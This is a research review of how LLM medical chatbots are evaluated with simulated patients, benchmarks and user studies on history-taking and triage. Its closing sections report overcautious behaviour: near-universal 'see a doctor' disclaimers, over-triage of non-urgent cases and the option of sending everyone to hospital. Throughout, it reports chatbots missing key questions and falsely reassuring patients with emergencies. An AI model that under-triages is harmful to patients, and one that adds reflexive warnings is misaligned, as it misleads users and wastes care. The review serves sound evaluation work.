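A test starts with a case record, which contains the symptoms, past illnesses, medicines, family history and usually the final diagnosis. Testers take it from an exam question, a published case report or a hospital file, or ask a clinician to write one. They give it to the simulated patient, usually an LLM, with instructions to answer in everyday language, reveal only what the interviewer asks about and invent nothing. The system under test receives little more than the opening complaint. It asks questions until it ends the interview or reaches a limit on turns.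 A grader, a physician or another LLM, then scores the transcript against a rubric that lists the facts a good interview should bring out or the faults that lower the score.

For the man with "indigestion", the record would include the tightness on hills, the relief at rest and his father's heart attack at 54. If the chatbot never asks about his family, the simulated patient never mentions the father, and the grader marks that item as missed. The simplest score is coverage, the share of checklist items that the chatbot's questions brought out. A chatbot that brings out seven of ten items scores 70%, whichever three it missed.

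The main attraction of simulated patients is scale. Johri, Jeong and colleagues, in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, estimated that their software could run 10,000 conversations in two to three days, with about 16 hours of expert checking. People would have needed about 500 hours to play the patients and another 650 to rate the conversations.

### Two early tests

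Johri and colleagues' framework, CRAFT-MD, appeared in 2025 and used 2,000 cases, most of them from US medical licensing questions. GPT-4 chose the right diagnosis from four options 82% of the time when it read the whole case, but 63% of the time when it had to interview a simulated patient first. Without the four options, it was right 49% of the time with the whole case and 26% with the interview.

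Unasked questions caused only part of this drop. When the researchers condensed each of GPT-4's conversations into a single paragraph, without adding information, its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 63% to 67%, so it had trouble using facts that were scattered over several turns. Dermatologists who read 180 of the conversations about skin disease judged the relevant history complete in 71% of GPT-4's, 51% of LLaMA-2's, 31% of GPT-3.5's and 9% of Mistral's. All four models and their scores are now obsolete, but later tests kept the design.

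The first AMIE study, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), used patient actors, who are people trained to play a patient from a written case. They performed each of 159 scenarios twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care physicians. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

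The researchers gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' interviews to find out whether it asked better questions or reasoned better from the answers. It diagnosed about as well from those transcripts as from its own interviews, and better than the physicians had. Tu and colleagues concluded that AMIE gathered information about as well as the physicians and interpreted it better.

"Equal at gathering information" means that both sets of transcripts supported a diagnosis equally well. That is an easy standard to meet, since the first ten turns of either interview were enough for an accurate list of possible conditions. If AMIE had never asked about allergies, this comparison would not have revealed it. The physicians were also unused to consulting by text chat. In Google's later study, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), physicians consulted by video.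 Only ten scenarios in the earlier study were designed to involve no new worrying diagnosis, although much of primary care consists of ruling disease out.

### Good questions and missing history

The most detailed recent test of this kind, *AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, June 2026), built simulated patients from the hospital records of 437 adults and had 12 models interview them. Each model could ask up to 15 questions, one per turn, and then had to give a diagnosis, a list of medicines and a summary of the history. GPT-5 graded the results on eight dimensions, starting each score at 5 and deducting points for listed faults.

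| Model | Questioning skill | Information coverage | Diagnosis and reasoning | Past medical history omitted | Uncertain answer not pursued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.99 | 2.48 | 3.55 | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.95 | 2.89 | 3.37 | 87% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 4.87 | 2.71 | 2.69 | 66% | 99% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 4.85 | 2.85 | 3.04 | 66% | 97% |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 4.80 | 3.02 | 2.63 | 63% | 93% |
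| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.91 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 67% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.81 | 2.08 | 2.73 | 95% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.98 | 2.77 | 2.87 | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.60 | 2.53 | 2.63 | 84% | 90% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4.82 | 2.42 | 2.87 | 69% | 98% |
| Baichuan-M2 | 4.81 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 69% | 98% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 4.43 | 2.74 | 2.86 | 62% | 92% |

The other dimensions were professional conduct (4.38 to 4.93), clear explanations (3.80 to 4.72), accuracy of the summary (3.19 to 4.21), medication safety (3.13 to 3.78) and the handling of ambiguous answers (2.57 to 3.32). GPT-5.5 had the best weighted average, 3.76, and the best score for questioning skill, but it omitted past medical history in 93% of consultations, more often than any other model except DeepSeek-V3.

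A model can get both results because "questioning skill" covers only the questions it asked. It loses points for questions that are repeated, unclear, confrontational, suggestive or abruptly off topic. A model that asked 15 polite, well-ordered questions about a cough would get full marks even if it never found out that the patient had heart failure.

The score suggests that GPT-5.5 rarely asked leading questions. It lost about 0.01 points on average for all five faults together, and repeated questions account for roughly half of that. The score drops by 0.25 points for each leading question, so GPT-5 can have flagged one in no more than about 4% of GPT-5.5's consultations. However, GPT-5 probably would not have flagged "anything else?" as leading.

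The missing past history probably matters, because these patients had an average age of 64 and their records contain more than five items of medical history per admission. The prompt also reminded the models of these topics by requiring a summary with separate fields for medical history, family history and allergies. The models were supposed to write "Not available" wherever information was missing, so a physician reading the summary cannot tell whether the patient didn't know or the model never asked.

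In one sample report, the model scored 4.5 for questioning skill, although the grader recorded several problems with its interview of a 71-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness. The model asked about his heart failure again after he had confirmed it, and never asked about allergies. When he gave an uncertain answer about earlier tests, it did not return to the subject. It asked mostly about swelling, weight gain and heart failure, and little about a heart attack, a clot in the lung or pneumonia.

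The figures on uncertain answers need more caution. The rubric counts a fault whenever the patient says something like "I'm not sure" and the model doesn't clarify or follow up within three turns. But a simulated patient may be unsure because the record doesn't contain the answer, and then no follow-up question can help. In *MeDxAgent* (2026), another simulation, the patient answers "I don't know" whenever the case lacks the information. The doctor model is instructed to change its line of questioning when this happens, which the first test's rubric would count as a fault.

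So a 90% failure rate in this test does not mean that models would mishandle 90% of real patients' doubts. The walk-in clinic study is still the better evidence. In that study, GPT-4, a much older model, seldom followed up on real patients' vague answers.

The patients are also unusual. Their records come from people admitted to intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, while the prompt describes a face-to-face visit to an outpatient clinic. Someone in respiratory failure would not sit and answer 15 questions, and the correct diagnosis may depend on tests done in hospital. Niu and colleagues repeated the test with 119 published case reports and with 67 patients, mostly adolescents, from a Chinese hospital's psychological inpatient records. GPT-5.5's coverage score was 2.58 on the case reports and 1.44 on the Chinese records, so intensive-care records alone don't explain its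 low coverage, but none of the three groups includes ordinary clinic patients.

*MentalHospital* (2026), a psychiatric simulation, found a similar imbalance. GPT-5.5's questions covered 85% of the items about the chief complaint but only 56% of those about mental status, which includes mood, thinking and behaviour. Models seem much better at following up the patient's opening complaint than at covering topics the interviewer has to raise.

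### What the missing facts do to the diagnosis

After an incomplete interview, a model may give a wrong diagnosis because it lacks facts or because it reasons poorly about the facts it has. To tell these apart, Niu and colleagues had the grader label a conversation "dialogue-sufficient" if it contained enough evidence to support at least one of the correct diagnoses. Depending on the model, the conversations for 298 to 332 of the 442 hospital admissions met this standard. In the remaining quarter to third, the model stopped or ran out of turns before it had enough evidence for a correct diagnosis.

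For 190 of the admissions, all 12 models had sufficient conversations. Every model's diagnosis score was 0.15 to 0.28 points higher on those admissions than on the whole set. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 3.81 on them and 3.55 on the whole set. Because the whole set includes the 190, the gap between them and the remaining admissions is larger. GPT-5.5's average on the remaining admissions works out at about 3.35, nearly half a point below its score on the 190.

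The unasked questions may not account for all of that half point, because the 190 cases in which every model, including the weakest, found enough evidence are probably also easier to diagnose. A cleaner experiment would add the missing facts to the insufficient transcripts and test the same models again. Even with enough evidence, GPT-5.5 fell 1.19 points short of full marks, a problem that better questions would not fix.

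Medication safety scores barely changed, with differences between −0.02 and +0.08. Niu and colleagues suggest that safe prescribing depends on other abilities, such as recognising when a drug is dangerous for a particular patient. The definition of "sufficient" may also explain the small differences, since a conversation can contain all the evidence for pneumonia and still leave out the patient's penicillin allergy.

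*MedRoundsQA* tested 15 models on 1,387 cases drawn from medical exams and published diagnostic cases. The models had up to 20 turns to interview a simulated patient, and their accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points lower than when they read the same case as a structured record. Reviewers then examined 943 consultations in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat or Gemini-2.5-Flash had reached the wrong diagnosis.

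| Type of failure | What happened | Share of failed consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty as output | The model hedged or recommended more tests although it had enough evidence | 40% |
| Insufficient elicitation | The model never asked the few questions that reviewers considered decisive | 30% |
| Syndrome-level collapse | The model gave a broad label when the case supported a specific diagnosis | 13% |
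| Protocol breakdown | The model never produced a usable diagnosis | 9% |

Insufficient elicitation included not asking whether a patient with possible heart failure gets breathless lying flat, or not asking about family history when the condition was hereditary. The 30% is a share of wrong diagnoses, so it excludes cases in which the models missed a decisive question but guessed correctly. Such cases may have been common, since Kimi-K2.5 had the best accuracy in the test, 42%, although its questions brought out only 14% of the recorded information.

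Three resident physicians used the same text interface on 60 of the harder cases. They were right 48% of the time after an average of 7 turns. Five models were right 27% of the time after an average of 12 turns, and the best of them scored 32%. An interview can therefore be short without being poor if the interviewer knows which questions to ask. The models are old, so the size of the gap has probably changed.

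### Turn limits and early stopping

A limit on turns forces any interviewer to leave something out. The effect is clearest in Thawinwisan's test of the Kyoto chatbot, with its undisclosed limit of 15 turns. The test relied less on software than most. Six lay people played the patients in 66 cases, and three physicians graded the transcripts without knowing which version of the chatbot had produced them.

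The researchers tested the model, Qwen3-14B, with a detailed prompt and a minimal one, each with and without internal reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before each question. The detailed prompt with reasoning had the best average coverage, 72%. The minimal prompt without reasoning covered 54%, and the rule-based symptom checker 51%. The detailed prompt alone and reasoning alone each gave about 60%. Coverage differed widely between parts of the history.

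| Part of the history | Detailed prompt, reasoning | Detailed prompt, no reasoning | Minimal prompt, reasoning | Minimal prompt, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present complaint | 79% | 77% | 70% | 60% |
| Associated symptoms | 80% | 76% | 79% | 76% |
| Past medical history | 93% | 36% | 54% | 46% |
| Family history | 98% | 7% | 59% | 21% |
| Social history | 45% | 12% | 19% | 21% |
| All items | 72% | 60% | 61% | 54% |

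Without reasoning, the detailed prompt reduced the chatbot's coverage of family history from 21% to 7%. The prompt put that topic near the end, and the model tended to stay on the early topics until the software ended the conversation. With reasoning, the same prompt and the same 15-turn limit produced 98% coverage. So 15 turns were enough to cover family history, provided the model did not use too many of them on earlier topics.

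The figures for social history are low partly because the prompt told the chatbot to ask only about smoking and alcohol, while the checklist also included occupation and other parts of daily life. Coverage also varied with the complaint, from 78% for palpitations to 46% for nausea and vomiting, though each complaint had only two cases.

Models also end consultations before they have to. In *MedRoundsQA*, 14 of the 15 models ended more than half of their consultations before the 20-turn limit. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) set no limit. Psychiatrists played the patients and disclosed the most important facts only if the model had built some rapport and asked specifically. The ordinary model stopped after a median of 8 turns and never went beyond 17. A version trained on simulated patients, with the same prompt and tools, took a median of 60 turns and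 got higher ratings for clinical skill.

Many patients, particularly unwell ones, may not tolerate sixty turns. But the comparison shows that an ordinary model can stop far too soon even with detailed instructions and unlimited time, and that training can change this.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, found the same habit in tests without a simulated patient, whose wording could have affected the results. The models they tested picked a missing fact from a list, received its value and decided whether to pick another or answer. Some tasks came from diagnostic decision trees in clinical guidelines, and others from logic, mathematics and biology. Models usually recognised that something was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems where they needed two more facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. Telling them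 the correct number hardly improved their choice of facts.

The researchers also scored whether a model had gathered enough information to determine the answer, separately from whether its answer was right. The distinction matters in medicine because the answers to exam-style cases are easy to guess. On the MediQ benchmark, Huang and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter model answered 60% to 70% of cases correctly from the incomplete initial information alone.

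### Patients who answer too well

Simulated patients generally stick to their records. In CRAFT-MD, dermatologists found almost no wrong answers to questions that the case covered, and rated about 94% of answers relevant and complete. Two senior physicians audited 32 conversations for *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a test based on real general practice records, and judged 96.9% of the patient's turns consistent with the record. But even at that rate, about 38% of 15-turn conversations would contain at least one inconsistent answer if the errors were independent.

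Some errors by simulated patients involve the facts that a history is supposed to establish. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, one simulated patient mentioned drinking wine occasionally, although its profile specified no alcohol. Another patient's profile didn't mention psychotherapy, so the patient described having had it in one interview and denied it in two others.

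Facts missing from the case record are a general problem for these tests. A case written for an exam lists the facts needed for the diagnosis and leaves out thousands of others. If the interviewer asks about one of those, the simulated patient can say "no" or "I don't know". "No" creates a pertinent negative that nobody established, while "I don't know" makes the patient oddly unaware of their own body. The *MedRoundsQA* team counted "no" as the correct reply about a symptom missing from the record when it chose its patient software, but the prompt it then used told the patient to say "I am not sure about that". Johri and colleagues warn that unreliable answers to questions the case doesn't cover may make models look less accurate than they are.

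In other ways, simulated patients make the interview easier. They have no reason to hide their drinking, they don't lose patience after ten questions, and they won't take "chest pain" to exclude "tightness" unless someone programs them to. Some participants in the dementia interviews gave up or had to leave, which simulated patients rarely do. An omission with such a cooperative patient is therefore informative, because the model only had to ask. A good score is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that the same questions would work with someone who is embarrassed or confused.

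Testers can make the patients more difficult. *MedRoundsQA* gave the same medical facts to patients with six levels of education, from someone who cannot read to a health professional. Accuracy differed by 7 to 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest levels. In one example, a patient with heart failure and little education talked about eating too much salt, and the model diagnosed a stomach complaint. A better-educated version of the same patient emphasised rapid weight gain and swelling. The model then asked about breathlessness when lying flat and got the diagnosis right. In Tu and colleagues' simulations, AMIE also diagnosed less accurately when the patient had low English literacy.

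These differences are worrying because patients with the least medical vocabulary depend most on good follow-up questions. However, the range overstates the effect of clear language. The instructions for the simulated health professional allow self-diagnosis, and the sample reply offers "acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, as a possibility, which gives the model a strong hint as well as a clearer history. The low-education patients are also an LLM's imitation, written partly in dialect, and real patients with little schooling may describe their symptoms quite differently.

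### Graders and checklists

Most of these scores come from machine graders. In *MedRoundsQA*, GPT-4o's judgments matched those of the majority of three resident physicians on 88% to 90% of diagnoses, but recognising a correct diagnosis is much easier than deciding whether a question was missing. Niu and colleagues had 20 medical experts rate the automated assessments of 120 consultations, and the median ratings were above 4.2 out of 5. But GPT-5 had already written those assessments, and getting experts to approve them is an easier test for it than matching scores the experts had produced independently. All 120 consultations came from four older models, so the experts checked none of GPT-5.5's. Studies that compare machine graders with clinicians more strictly find larger disagreements.

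A separate problem with checklists is that missing an item may do no harm. Thawinwisan's physicians built each checklist from whatever the written case mentioned, important or not. *MedRoundsQA* counts every filled field in a 24-part record, including examination findings that the model had already received and had no reason to ask about. Its coverage figures of 10% to 37% therefore probably make the interviews look worse than they were. The omitted medical histories in Niu and colleagues' test are more serious, but the rubric doesn't assess whether the missing history would have changed that patient's care.

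### Newer models

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from September 2026, avoids some of these problems and includes models newer than GPT-5.5. Clinicians wrote its 333 cases and chose the topics the interviewer must ask about in each, typically four. The model gets credit for a topic only if it asks about it, even if the patient volunteers the information. The model also has to order the right examinations and record a diagnosis. A "strict pass" requires the correct diagnosis, every must-ask topic and every required action.

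| Model | Correct diagnosis | Must-ask topics covered | Strict pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.4% | 79.5% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 73.5% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.2% | 90.8% | 23.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 88.0% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 89.9% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 84.4% | 28.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 87.8% | 8.1% |

The low rate of strict passes is mostly due to missed examinations and other required actions, rather than poor history taking. Claude Opus 5 completed all of these actions in only 44% of cases, which limits its strict passes however well it questions the patient. The best models now cover about 90% of the must-ask topics.

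This improvement is real, but smaller than a comparison with GPT-5.5's 93% omission rate suggests. GPT-4o omitted past medical history in two thirds of Niu and colleagues' consultations, yet it covers nearly 80% of the topics here. Much of the difference between the two tests must therefore come from the shorter, more selective checklist. Within this test, missed topics fell from 20.5% with GPT-4o to 12% with GPT-6 Astra. Progress has not been steady, since Claude Opus 5.5 matches its predecessor on diagnosis but covers fewer topics.

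The same caution about software applies here, because GPT-5.4-mini both played the patient and judged whether the model had asked about each topic. When Fang and colleagues tried other models in both roles on 50 cases, the rankings stayed fairly stable, so the comparison between models is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Thirty clinicians rated the simulated conversations as more realistic than reference dialogues adapted from real ones, but this may be due as much to weaknesses in the reference dialogues as to the realism of the simulated patients.

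Average coverage can also be 90% when many interviews are incomplete. If every case had exactly four must-ask topics and the model never missed more than one per interview, 90% coverage would mean that 40% of interviews left out something the clinicians considered essential. If the model missed all four whenever it missed any, 10% of interviews would be incomplete. For a clinic that relies on the history, the share of interviews with nothing essential missing is more useful than average coverage.

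## Experiments on false reassurance

A missed question does the most harm when the system then tells the patient that nothing serious is wrong. The chatbot that interviewed the 58-year-old man falsely reassured him for three reasons. It never asked whether the tightness went away when he stood still. It gave too little weight to the fact that the discomfort came on when he walked uphill. It also accepted the word "indigestion", which he had used for the problem from the start.

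Better questions would fix only the first of these problems. A model that gives too little weight to the facts it has may do the same with new ones, and a model that adopts the patient's view may never ask for more information. Experiments can separate the causes by controlling which facts the model receives and how the patient presents them.

### People using a chatbot at home

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone at home deciding whether to seek care, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

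Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each consulted a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used their usual methods, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave each model the whole scenario and asked it the same questions directly.

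| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The participants did much worse than the models did alone. In all three chatbot groups, fewer than 34.5% of answers named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action. The control group chose the right course about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, so the chatbots probably did not cause this tendency, though they did not correct it.

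Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine apparently never did.

Missing information does not explain every failure. Two participants sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In two of the 30 conversations, the model started with a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. Several participants also asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which largely limited the conversation to one explanation.

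### What better questions would have changed

Information was lost both when participants described the scenario to the models and when they interpreted the replies. The three models mentioned a relevant condition in an average of 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario. Participants then named a relevant condition at most half as often as the models mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and participants were not very good at telling which ones to keep.

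A system that questioned its users well could have recovered much of the first loss. If the models had named a relevant condition 95% of the time, and participants had still kept half of what they heard, about 48% of participants would have named one, roughly the same as the control group without a chatbot. This estimate may be too high, because the 95% comes from asking the models directly for a list of conditions, while a participant may ask only what to do.

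The models' own judgment limited how much better questioning could have helped participants choose a course of action. Given every fact in the scenario, the models chose correctly 56% of the time on average. Even if the models had asked perfect questions and participants had always followed their advice, the participants' score would therefore have risen by only about 12 percentage points.

The experiment has two limitations. The participants were not ill, so they described symptoms they had read about instead of ones they felt. The models date from 2024, and OpenAI told OPB that it has since corrected some of the problems (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit.

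They have some evidence for that doubt. When they replaced the participants with simulated users, 61% of the simulated users named a relevant condition. A model's score on this measure with simulated users in a given scenario did not predict its score with people, and its score on choosing a course of action did so only weakly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated users were either all correct or all wrong about what to do, while the real participants were never unanimous.

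### The test of ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the system without human users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health feature, on 7 January 2026, and the researchers, at Mount Sinai in New York, began testing it two days later. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They tested each of the 60 cases under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of insurance, and whether someone else had commented on the symptoms. This produced 960 responses.

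Three physicians set the correct level of urgency. The main results come from the half of the cases for which they accepted only one level.

| Correct advice | Cases | Responses with the correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged patients in 33 of 64 responses to emergency cases (52%), each time advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged patients in 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent cases (65%), mostly by one level, but sent none of them to an emergency department.

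The explanations show how a model can have a decisive fact and still underrate it. One emergency was an asthma attack in a man who had used his inhaler four times without relief. ChatGPT Health called his raised carbon dioxide "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then pointed out that he was still speaking in full sentences. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. In some responses ChatGPT Health recognised the condition, called it early or mild, and still advised waiting.

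These two conditions account for all four emergency cases, and asthma alone for 28 of the 33 errors. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), gives the "more than half" result without mentioning this. In the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, one reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies. The researchers then tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, and ChatGPT Health triaged all 128 responses correctly. Across both sets, the under-triage rate is 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses real emergencies, because the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

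The same reviewer argued that the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests, since changing a patient's race or sex had hardly affected the advice. The model's stated confidence averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and it did not predict which answers were wrong once the researchers accounted for differences between cases.

### When a friend says it is nothing

Comments from other people had a limited effect on the model's advice. In cases where the physicians had accepted two adjacent levels of urgency, the advice differed from the model's baseline answer in 32 of 240 responses with such a comment and 8 of 240 without one. The effect was not significant in cases with a single correct answer.

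Ramaswamy and colleagues describe this in their abstract as what happens when family or friends minimise symptoms, but according to their methods, some of the comments were false alarms. Only 21 of the 40 changes in advice were towards less urgent care. In 30 of the 32 responses that changed after a comment, the new advice was still within the range the physicians considered acceptable.

This is a mild test of minimising because the prompt added a line such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" to a complete list of symptoms. A patient who thinks the problem is minor may also leave symptoms out, as the 58-year-old did when he denied having chest pain. The model then gets a reassuring tone and a missing fact, and asking questions can recover only the missing fact.

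### Suicide-crisis alerts

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a US service. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each with and without medical test results. The banner appeared in four of these 14 cases, and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten.

The banner's appearance bore little relation to the patient's danger. When a 27-year-old described thoughts of an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when no test results were given and in none of the 16 when normal results were included. It appeared in 23 of 32 responses to a patient who had daily suicidal thoughts but had not identified a method. The researchers call the alerts inverted relative to clinical risk, but with only seven scenarios, "erratic" is a safer description.

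In both versions of the overdose case, the model's text still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians had accepted as one of two appropriate levels. A missing banner therefore does not mean that the model reassured the patient. But only the banner takes someone straight to help, and normal blood tests are no reason to leave it out.

*Large language models for late-life depression* tested whether chatbots' responses to 30 crisis cases included every element of a proper crisis response. ChatGPT's responses were complete in 40% of cases, Gemini's in 27% and those of Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 13%.

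### A test that allowed no questions

The Mount Sinai test did not let ChatGPT Health take a history. Each case was a single message in a new conversation, and the model had to reply with one of four letters, an explanation and a confidence score. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the prompt also told the model to choose a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. The 52% therefore measures how the model weighed the facts it was given, not whether it would have asked for missing ones.

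An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access to it at the time.

A reviewer had made a similar objection before publication and suggested letting the model answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the fixed format because it made the answers easy to score, and they listed it as a limitation. They also argued that the model is unlikely to perform better in real use, because real users give less complete information than the test cases did. The Oxford conversations support their claim about users, but their conclusion about performance assumes that the model would not ask for the missing information, and the test did not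 allow it to ask.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six newer general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the baseline versions of the same 60 cases. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in Australia. They varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer but kept the medical facts the same.

| Message | Answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
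| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

Free text looks more dangerous here partly because of the scoring. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage was graded as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis without test results, the models' typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not check them. Two LLM graders had to reduce this advice to a single letter and were instructed to ignore the conditional part.

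The format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with an asthma case of their own, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 responses when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the count rose from 0 to 25.

Part of the disagreement is medical. Ramaswamy and colleagues believe that no experienced clinician would delay care in their emergency cases, but the physician who audited the replication did not think an emergency department was the only defensible choice for the asthma patient. Asthma produced most of the original errors, so much of the 52% depends on who is right, and one auditor is not enough to settle that.

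The replication still ended after one message. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the model did not know, and 37% included a direct question. An answer such as "go now if the tightness returns within four hours" leaves the patient to judge alone whether the condition applies. That is better than plain reassurance, but patients must pick out and apply the right part of a long answer, which participants in the Oxford study did poorly.

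Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for a test with several turns, in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance and the model can ask questions before it decides. They consider this the most important experiment missing from the field, including from their own work. The product has also changed since January, when ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. By June, OpenAI reported that its free default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, matched its frontier models on its own health tests (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*).

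### Answers written for patients

A model may also reassure more when its prompt indicates that it is talking to a patient. In *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026) gave 80 written cases to GPT-5.2 Instant. Of these, 24 contained red flags, such as signs of a joint infection. The model answered each case once for a patient, once for a general physician and once for an orthopaedic surgeon. All three prompts prohibited follow-up questions.

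Two surgeons graded the answers. They counted an answer as under-triage if it failed to recommend timely urgent care, or if it contained reassurance likely to cause delay, even when other parts sounded urgent. This makes the study one of the more direct measurements of false reassurance.

| Audience named in the prompt | Red-flag cases under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Patient | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| General physician | 6 of 24 (25%) |
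| Orthopaedic surgeon | 3 of 24 (13%) |

Missing information cannot explain the difference, because every prompt gave the same facts. Only the difference between the patient and surgeon prompts was statistically significant, and barely (p = 0.049). The graders were not told which prompt had produced each answer, but they must often have been able to tell from the plain language. They may also have found the same advice less urgent when the model worded it gently, though a patient could easily read it that way too.

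The patient prompt changed the audience and the tone of the answer, while the clinical description stayed in professional language. Fraile Navarro and colleagues instead rewrote the description in a patient's words. When the models had to answer with a letter, this raised their accuracy across all 60 cases from 82% to 84%. The two experiments used different models and cases, but together they suggest that a patient's informal wording may matter less than how models adjust their answers for patients.

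Gökmen and colleagues also wrote 20 pairs of cases that differed in a single detail, such as a fever or a history of cancer. In six pairs the advice did not change as it should have, mostly because the model did not give more urgent advice when a red flag was present. Learning the detail in an interview would not have helped those patients.

### Disclaimers and referrals

As a simpler protection, developers often have the model tell everyone to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, sent 227 real patient questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Of the 908 responses, 97% advised consulting a professional, at least if the symptoms continued or got worse. The advice was more urgent for more urgent questions, and all but 4 of the 160 responses to high-urgency questions recommended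 a doctor outright.

These figures cannot show that the models avoided false reassurance. The grader, GPT-4o, recorded only the strongest referral in a response, so "this is almost certainly reflux, but see your doctor" would have scored as an explicit referral. The chatbot that told the 58-year-old man he had nothing to worry about also mentioned his doctor's appointment. Reis and colleagues also did not assess whether the medical advice was correct.

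People learn little from advice that appears in nearly every answer. The published counts imply that at least 57% of responses to low-urgency questions told the person to see a professional, although self-care or a delayed visit would have been reasonable. The evidence on whether disclaimers change behaviour is mixed. Reis and colleagues cite one study in which disclaimers had little effect on how people perceived or used the advice, and another in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional.

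### The cost of needless alarm

A system can eliminate false reassurance by sending everyone to hospital. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an overall accuracy of 89% for six models, but half of its 50 cases were emergencies. A program that always recommended the emergency department would have scored 50% and missed no emergencies. A low under-triage rate is therefore hard to interpret without the over-triage rate.

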